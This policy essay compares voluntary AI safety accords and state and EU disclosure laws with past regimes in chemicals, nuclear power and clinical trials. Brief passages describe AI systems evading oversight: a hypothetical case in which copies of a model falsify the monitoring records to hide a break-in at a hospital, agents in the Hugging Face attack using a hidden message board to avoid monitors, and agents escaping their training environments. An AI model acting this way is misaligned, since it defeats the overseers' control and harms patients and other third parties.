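IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, which fills about a page. Each company is to have four layers of control:

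1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
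4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

Apart from the outside auditor, this resembles a bank's three lines of defence. The companies will also meet regularly to agree standards, and according to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Suppose the company that is three weeks from releasing a model with strong hacking abilities had signed the Accord. Its internal team would test the safeguards, an outside auditor would review them, and the board committee would receive a report on any weakness. None of the earlier codes required this much, and a conscientious committee could make good use of the report. But the Accord does not require the company to delay the release until it has fixed the weakness.

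The public might never hear about the weakness either, because the auditor reports to the board committee and the company has no duty to publish the findings or a summary of them. The Accord does not name any auditors or say how they should qualify, so the company chooses its own. The Accord also contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description.

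A committee can also act only on the concerns it hears about. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face, while executives called for faster testing. The internal team in the Accord would help only if it could bypass those executives and report such concerns to the board.

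### How well companies have kept their promises

It is too early for evidence about the Accord, but researchers have measured how much AI companies disclose voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores developers on 100 questions about what they make public, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The index does not test compliance with any code, though several codes include commitments to transparency.

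*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency and found an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models after release. They often published test results, but without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

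The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed an average of about 17 previously undisclosed items each. Most of the gain was lost by the next edition, when the average fell by 17 points.

Part of that fall comes from a change in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers added new questions in 2025 and made several of the old ones harder to satisfy, and Stanford Report (2025) gives the same warning. The mix of companies also changed. But the harder questions applied to every company, and scores fell by very different amounts: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies had stopped publishing information they previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its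 training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers.

Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, because the industry is under no steady pressure to disclose. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better able than consumers to demand information. IBM also has fewer secrets to protect than a frontier AI company. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, which is backed by law, scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

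Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and asked each question about every company. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. The search ended in December 2024, so the scores are two years old.

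The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models received these points automatically.

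A company may have scored low because it did nothing, or because it did not publish what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores are also not fully reliable, because many of the promises were vague. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

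The study also cannot show whether signing changed anything. King and Lenox followed members and non-members for years, but Wang and colleagues had one set of scores and no comparison group. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed next averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments, in which case the code mostly described what its signatories were doing anyway.

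They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify compliance, for example through a report six months after signing. The Accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, since most of its signatories build frontier models. But it does not specify what evidence would show that a control works, and it requires no public report.

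### Whether voluntary codes help or delay legislation

The best argument for voluntary codes is that they are quick. The companies signed the Accord about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The governor signed the Illinois law in the month of the attack, but many of its duties begin only in 2028. Companies also know more than legislators about how their models fail. Wang and colleagues add that a voluntary code lets companies try different methods and can apply in several countries at once.

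A code can also serve as a draft for later law. The Seoul signatories promised to write safety frameworks, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such frameworks. Legislators had existing frameworks to work from, and companies that had kept their promise had less to fear from the new duty.

Offshore oil drilling shows how safety standards written by industry can fail. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and the federal government adopted some of them as regulations. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, found that the institute's role as the industry's chief lobbyist had weakened its standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator",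 which almost any operator could meet.

The institute also spent years persuading the regulator to rely on voluntary practices instead of requiring every company to have a full safety management system. The government imposed the requirement only after the disaster, almost two decades after Britain did. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both regions. The commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation. The figures do not isolate the effect of the missing rule, but they make it hard to argue that the voluntary practices protected workers as well as the rule would have.

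Critics fear that the Accord will also take the place of a law. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Congress, however, was already at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete and consensus was hard to reach. The Accord can therefore hardly have blocked a law, though opponents of the next bill can cite it. A fairer test of the critics' fear will be whether the six companies support or resist a bill that would turn the four layers into legal duties.

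### The Accord compared with INPO

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | about 180 | 22, including every licensed operator | 6 |
| Who checks | the company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | an internal team and an auditor the company chooses |
| Who sees the results | the trade association | the chief executive and the insurer | a committee of the company's board |
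| Cost of failing | expulsion, never used | higher premiums, then suspension | none stated |
| Regulator behind the code | none that enforced it | the NRC, which can shut a plant | no federal regulator of frontier models |

The Accord improves on the original Responsible Care because it requires someone outside the company to check it. But six auditors working for six AI companies could each invent their own test, whereas INPO judges every nuclear plant against the same written standards, so a chief executive can see when a plant scores worse than others. The AI companies might solve this by using their regular meetings to agree on a common standard and show one another their results.

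INPO does not publish its reports on individual plants either, because it believes that staff would stop speaking frankly to inspectors. This secrecy is tolerable because the insurer reads the reports and the NRC carries out its own inspections. Under the Accord, the results can stay inside the company, so publication matters more for AI than for nuclear power.

No federal agency has the NRC's role for AI. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government encourages developers to give it and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers may decline, and the government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public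 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish it. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but has not explained how it would work.

California comes closer to providing a regulator. If a company wrote the Accord's four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the layers would become legally enforceable there, but the Accord doesn't require companies to do this.

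Some of the conditions that helped INPO would be hard to reproduce. When the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar body for oil drilling, the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected that the industry had too many companies and more than one right way to drill a well. It also warned that cooperation between rivals might break competition law and expose trade secrets. The number of companies is less of a problem in AI, which has few frontier developers, but the other objections apply fully. A utility reveals very little by explaining how its pump failed, whereas an AI company that explains how its agents escaped from their training environment may reveal its training methods to rivals who want the same customers.

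The six companies have some reason to care about one another's conduct, since an incident at one can bring demands to regulate them all. But the chemical companies had the same reason after Bhopal. The attack on Hugging Face has led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI, while OpenAI's competitors may gain customers. Congress could change these incentives by making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. Each would then have good reason to want competent inspectors inside the others. This would require legislation, as it did for the nuclear operators, who were already liable for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act when they founded INPO.

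## What mandatory disclosure has achieved in other fields

Making every frontier developer pay for its rivals' accidents would be a large change to American law. A disclosure duty demands much less, but it improves a company's conduct only if several things happen in turn:

1. The company reports truthfully.
2. Somebody reads the report and understands it.
3. The reader can do something about it, such as buy elsewhere, sue or change the law.
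4. The company feels the effect and changes its conduct in the way the legislators wanted.

This is a shortened version of the "action cycle" that *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) used to rate eight American disclosure systems. It judged three highly effective, including company accounts, three moderately effective, and two failures. In one of the failures, some states published hospitals' safety records, but most patients kept relying on their doctors, friends and families. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to eighteen policies in the United States and abroad, which it calls "targeted transparency", and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

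A disclosure law can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels on food in order to reduce heart disease and cancer. A shopper might respond to the label by choosing cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which does little to prevent either disease.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the accident at Bhopal. Manufacturing plants above a certain size must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year into air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures plant by plant. The law set no limit on the releases, most of which were legal.

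In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoia. The total in their own first reports was 2.7 billion pounds. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), total reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Most of the fall came in the first five years, when companies could make cheap changes such as new cleaning procedures.

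Investors reacted to the reports. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that on the day the EPA first released the data in June 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million more in stock value than would otherwise be expected. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

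This looks like the whole chain operating, but there are other explanations. Cohen (2001) warned in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that nobody fully understood why companies had responded. Investors may have been forecasting fines and clean-up costs. The companies that lost most may also have been about to face the toughest regulation, in which case they would have cut emissions whatever their shareholders thought.

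Fung and colleagues found that most home buyers, job seekers and consumers did not consider toxic releases in their decisions. Those who acted on the data were mainly legislators and regulators. The alarming totals helped win support for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which brought new controls on toxic air pollution. Reported air releases fell by 61% between 1988 and 1999, partly because of these controls, which Congress might not have imposed without the inventory.

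It is also unclear how much of the fall was real. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and can choose among several methods. Graham and Miller cite a study of waste reported between 1991 and 1994 in which half the reductions came only from changes in reporting. For instance, a plant could reclassify its recycling as part of production, which it did not have to report. If the same share applied to all releases over the whole period, which nobody has shown, the true fall would be 23%. Changes in reporting could also increase a company's figures. When paper mills adopted new estimating methods in 1994, some reported ten times as much methanol as before.

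Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the reports against the EPA's own air monitors, which did not always show reductions to match the large drops that companies reported. But Currie and Schmieder (2008) linked the inventory to American birth and death records and found that babies exposed to more of the reported chemicals before birth were born earlier and lighter. They calculated that the reported cuts in three chemicals could explain about 3.9% of the decline in infant mortality during the 1990s. Such a pattern would be hard to find if the reports were mostly false. Most likely, pollution did fall, though by less than companies reported, and disclosure was one of several causes.

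The inventory's greatest weakness is that it measures releases in pounds, although a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which gave managers who wanted to get out of the rankings a reason to first cut the chemicals they released in the largest amounts, or to switch to a chemical that was not on the EPA's list, even if it was more toxic. Even so, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals.

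Even a crude measure is useful if everybody reports it every year. King and Lenox needed the inventory's data on both members and non-members to show that Responsible Care had not sped up its members' pollution cuts. Annual reporting also lets readers check the government's claims. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) correctly reported that releases fell by 21% between 2014 and 2023. On the same day, Borst (2025) pointed out in E&E News, also correctly, that they had risen from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

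### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Since January 1998, restaurants in much of Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Inspectors use a 100-point checklist and deduct points for failings such as rodent droppings. Customers see the grade just as they decide where to eat, understand it at once, and can usually walk to another restaurant. The design is hard to improve on, and for years it was the standard example of disclosure that works.

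The main evidence came from a 2003 study by two economists, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie. They found that restaurants' inspection scores rose, that customers favoured those with good grades, and that fewer people went to hospital with illnesses caused by food. In 1998 such admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected the whole state:

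(−13.3) − (+3.2) = −16.5 percentage points.

In their full model, they added a second comparison, with digestive illnesses such as ulcers that a cleaner kitchen should not prevent, and estimated the effect of the grades at about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they could identify.

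Ho and his colleagues had meant to build on this result with a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. While designing it, they found that hospital admissions there varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous.

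The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state before the grades began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was fading by 1998, and it also faded in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
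|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the 2003 method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The estimated reduction in illness was much the same as in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected a flaw in the original model, the effect of the grades disappeared.

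In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in those counties too. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since cases were falling before the grades began and fell twice as fast in Orange County in 1998 as in Los Angeles. The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the best-known evidence for this is no longer reliable.

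Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores or customers' choices, so those parts of the chain may well have worked. Other research suggests that diners do respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to earn a second alert.

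But a better score does not always mean a cleaner kitchen. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, cites evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may be tempted to score the restaurant more generously.

### Clinical trials that nobody reported

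A restaurant owner cannot avoid disclosure, because an inspector awards the grade and anyone can see whether it is in the window, but the sponsor of a drug trial has to file its own results. If disappointing trials stay unpublished, doctors will think a drug works better than it does. A 2007 law therefore requires the sponsors of many American trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion.

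DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every registered trial whose results were due by September 2019. Of the 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, and 64% had reported by the time of the check, including those that were late. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The government could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but it had not fined anybody.

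Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This suggests that some of the failures came from disorganisation rather than concealment, since a large drug company employs people to file such reports, while a university researcher may have nobody to help. If so, frontier developers should find it easy to report on time, though the finding is less reassuring about what their reports would contain.

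The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law on reporting clinical trial results. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reviewed 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020, and found that only about half had met the requirements. The obvious explanation is that penalties went unused, but nobody can say how much fines would have helped, because there has been no period of enforcement to compare. Mandatory reporting can be nearly complete, though. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* found that the data behind the EPA's annual report on toxic releases were 99% complete.

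DeVito and his colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors must register a trial near its start. AI developers do not publicly register their safety tests before running them. If a company ran ten tests and published the six with comforting results, an outsider would not know that the other four existed.

### When disclosure made advice worse

Even a truthful report that reaches the right reader can do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment with jars of coins. Some participants saw the jars briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money was in each, earning more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, could study the jars closely and then send the guessers a suggested figure.

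The researchers paid some advisers more when the guess was accurate and others more when it was high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. Half of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict learned about it.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

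Disclosing the conflict made the guessers more sceptical, but it also led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00. The guessers marked the advice down by only an extra $2.67, so their guesses still rose by $1.33. They earned less than guessers who did not know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and his colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply, and they may feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. The experiment shows that a warning is of little use to people who cannot tell how much to adjust for it. But the advisers were students playing for small sums with strangers they would never advise again, and a real adviser has a reputation to protect, so the experiment does not show that disclosing conflicts usually backfires.

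This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a company states that its new model may help people break into computers. Its executives may feel they have been honest and can now release the model, while a hospital that reads the statement cannot tell whether to spend another $10,000 or $10 million on security.

### How AI safety reports compare

These cases suggest that disclosure works best when companies report comparable measures, the reports reach someone who can act on them, outsiders can check their accuracy, and regulators penalise companies that break the rules. AI safety reports fall furthest short on comparable measures.

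AI risk has no standard unit. One company might report that its model broke into 30 of 100 test servers, another that its model saved skilled hackers 40% of their time, and a third that its model reached "medium" on the company's own scale. A reader could not rank the three by risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so legislators have no agreed method to require.

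Giving every company the same 100 servers would help, but the score would still not measure risk, which also depends on the safeguards around the model, who can use it and how well the likely targets defend themselves. Once a single score became important, developers might also train their models to do well on it, much as factory managers concentrated on pounds. Training compute can be compared across companies, but it measures the size of a training run and is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

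Cohen reports that researchers who tried to build broad measures of environmental performance across industries often found it nearly impossible, and argues for disclosing management practices alongside emissions. AI companies could similarly report comparable facts about their conduct: how many serious incidents they had, how many days they took to report each one, and whether they finished their tests before release. A regulator could use these facts to identify careless companies and start with them, though a hospital could not use them to judge how dangerous a model is.

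The prospects of finding an audience for AI safety reports are better. Most people ignored the Toxics Release Inventory, but it still influenced Congress. Safety reports could likewise have an effect even though few chatbot users will read 200 pages, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have been customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. Banks' reports on their mortgage lending also had an effect. Regulators considered them when a bank applied to merge, and according to Fung and colleagues, banks tended to improve their lending to local communities before they applied. Large business customers, insurers and state officials could all read AI safety reports closely, but most of them don't make a decision like the merger approval, in which a bad report would stop the company from getting something it wanted.

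The accuracy of disclosures is in serious doubt. The EPA had air monitors that did not depend on the factories' own estimates. Kierans and colleagues argue that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to assess whether the safety measures companies report really reduce the main risks. Publishing more detail would help outsiders to check, but it could also give away trade secrets. An official at one company told Cohen that he had tried to reconstruct his own company's production process from public records on emissions and permits, and had come within a few percentage points.

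California and New York can fine frontier developers that break their disclosure laws, but the government could also fine the sponsors of clinical trials. The AI laws may be harder to enforce. Anyone who looks at the website can see that a trial result is missing, and officials need to check little more than the deadline to prove the breach. A safety report that arrives on time but describes a dangerous model as "adequately safeguarded" may be as unhelpful to the public as a missing trial result, and proving it false would take an expert with access to the model.

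## What developers must now disclose about their models and risks

How much a company can rely on a phrase like "adequately safeguarded" depends on what the law requires it to report, to whom and by when. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives companies until 2028 to publish a safety framework.

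### The documents the EU requires

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

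The documentation describes how the provider built, trained and tested the model. A software firm that adapts the model to schedule operations in hospitals can get an account of the model's abilities and limits from the provider. The training summary is the only one of these documents that the provider must publish, so the hospitals' patients can't get that account.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks beyond the catastrophes covered by the American laws. These risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a provider might have to assess how well its model can deceive voters, even though the deception would not kill anyone or damage property.

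The Act states these duties in general terms, without specifying how much testing is enough or what a report on severe risks should contain. The EU Code of Practice exists largely to provide such details.

### How the EU Code of Practice works

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documentation. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

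Under that last chapter, signatories meet the duty to assess severe risks by writing a safety framework and sending the AI Office a report on each model. As *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes, the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing or testing other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

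Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that a company can prove compliance with the Act by following the Code. A company that does not sign must prove compliance in another adequate way. In a dispute, a signatory would mainly have to show that it followed the Code. Another company might first have to persuade the AI Office that its own method was adequate, and then show that it had followed that method. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

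Kroet (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, includes 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

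Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act, whereas a company that leaves the White House Accord has no remaining duties under it. This is the main difference between the two arrangements. Independent experts also wrote the EU Code, while the chemical industry wrote Responsible Care for itself. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since easier compliance for signatories is meant to attract signatures, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company can resist the pressure.

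### California's four disclosures

SB 53 relies more on publication. According to the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. It must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address the risks from models it uses in-house, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons.

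Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. A company below the revenue threshold need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

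Companies can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. The law partly makes an existing practice compulsory. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The other two disclosures go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models. This wording is weak because a company that assessed nothing in that period would have nothing to summarise. The company's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but the company decides how often to assess them.

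A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the state had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

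### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but complained that it placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning the law with California's. Most of the text is now identical, but the two laws differ in how much the state can ask for and how quickly.

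The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A large developer must file a statement with this office naming its main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. It may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the office cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

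The office can also write new reporting rules, for example to require companies to submit more information after an incident. A company needs the office's approval to submit its summaries of in-house risk on a different schedule, while in California it only has to tell the state.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as the third built on the same template. Its main addition is a required yearly outside audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the first such requirement in any state. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

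The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to be audited from 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Companies must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare many models without copying figures by hand, though such comparisons will be of limited use while every company measures risk differently.

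In 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks, but it will not require them to have a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because the same companies need one in California and New York.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | since August 2025 | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
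| Who receives confidential reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports |
| Large developer's safety framework | sent to the AI Office | public | public | public |
| Report on a new model | sent to the AI Office | public | public | public |
| Risk from in-house use | part of the report on the model | confidential, normally every 3 months | confidential, normally every 3 months | confidential, normally every 3 months |
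| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | no separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The EU entries for the framework, the report on a new model and the incident deadlines come from the Code, so they describe what signatories do.

### One model from training to an incident

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the EU Code and sells its models in all these places. In March 2028 it starts training a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

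When training starts in March 2028, the company needs a published framework in all three states and current statements of ownership in New York and Illinois. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Because the company planned a run 30 times that size, the two weeks began before training started.

In June, the model is good enough for the company's engineers to use in-house for writing code and running experiments. The company publishes nothing about this, but its next quarterly summaries to the three states must cover any assessment it has made of the risk from this use. The AI Office will read about the in-house use later, in the report on the model.

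When the company releases the model in September, it publishes a transparency report that can serve for all three states, as long as the risk summaries are machine-readable. For the EU, it sends the AI Office its report on the model, prepares the documentation for business customers and publishes the summary of training content.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 October, engineers discover that copies of the model have been falsifying the records that the company's monitoring system reads. This hid the copies while they broke into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has had to cancel operations. If patients are in imminent danger, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by 17 October. The deadline for reporting to the AI Office falls between 4 and 17 October, depending on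 the harm.

The company will probably send California its report on Thursday too, since the contents are nearly the same. In effect, the strictest state sets the deadline for the country. Crowell & Moring similarly describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

The reports must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a "short and plain" description of what happened. The reporting systems in all three states must also include a question about whether the incident involved in-house use. If a company later learns, for example, that its model had been falsifying records since July, it may send an amended report, but none of the three states requires one. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require amended reports.

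The public cannot demand to see the reports, which are exempt from all three states' public-records laws. Each state will instead publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming companies, and California will publish the first in January 2027. If an incident forces a hospital to cancel operations, journalists will probably report it before the state does. They are less likely to hear about an incident that never left the company's own network.

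### Which incidents count

The imagined company might also argue that it had nothing to report. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of these events:

1. someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
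4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The definition leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's parameters and nobody was hurt, the company would probably have no duty under these laws to report the theft. By the time the stolen model had injured someone, the state would have lost months it could have used to prepare.

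The hospital case would probably count as deception, since the model falsified the records its monitors read. But the company would first have to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the laws define. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubt. The agents' hidden message board looks like an attempt to avoid monitoring, but lawyers could argue at length about whether it showed such a risk.

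In California, the reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, but Mondaq's guide points out that the law does not define "discover". A company might therefore claim that it discovers an incident only when its internal investigation ends. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay the report by investigating slowly.

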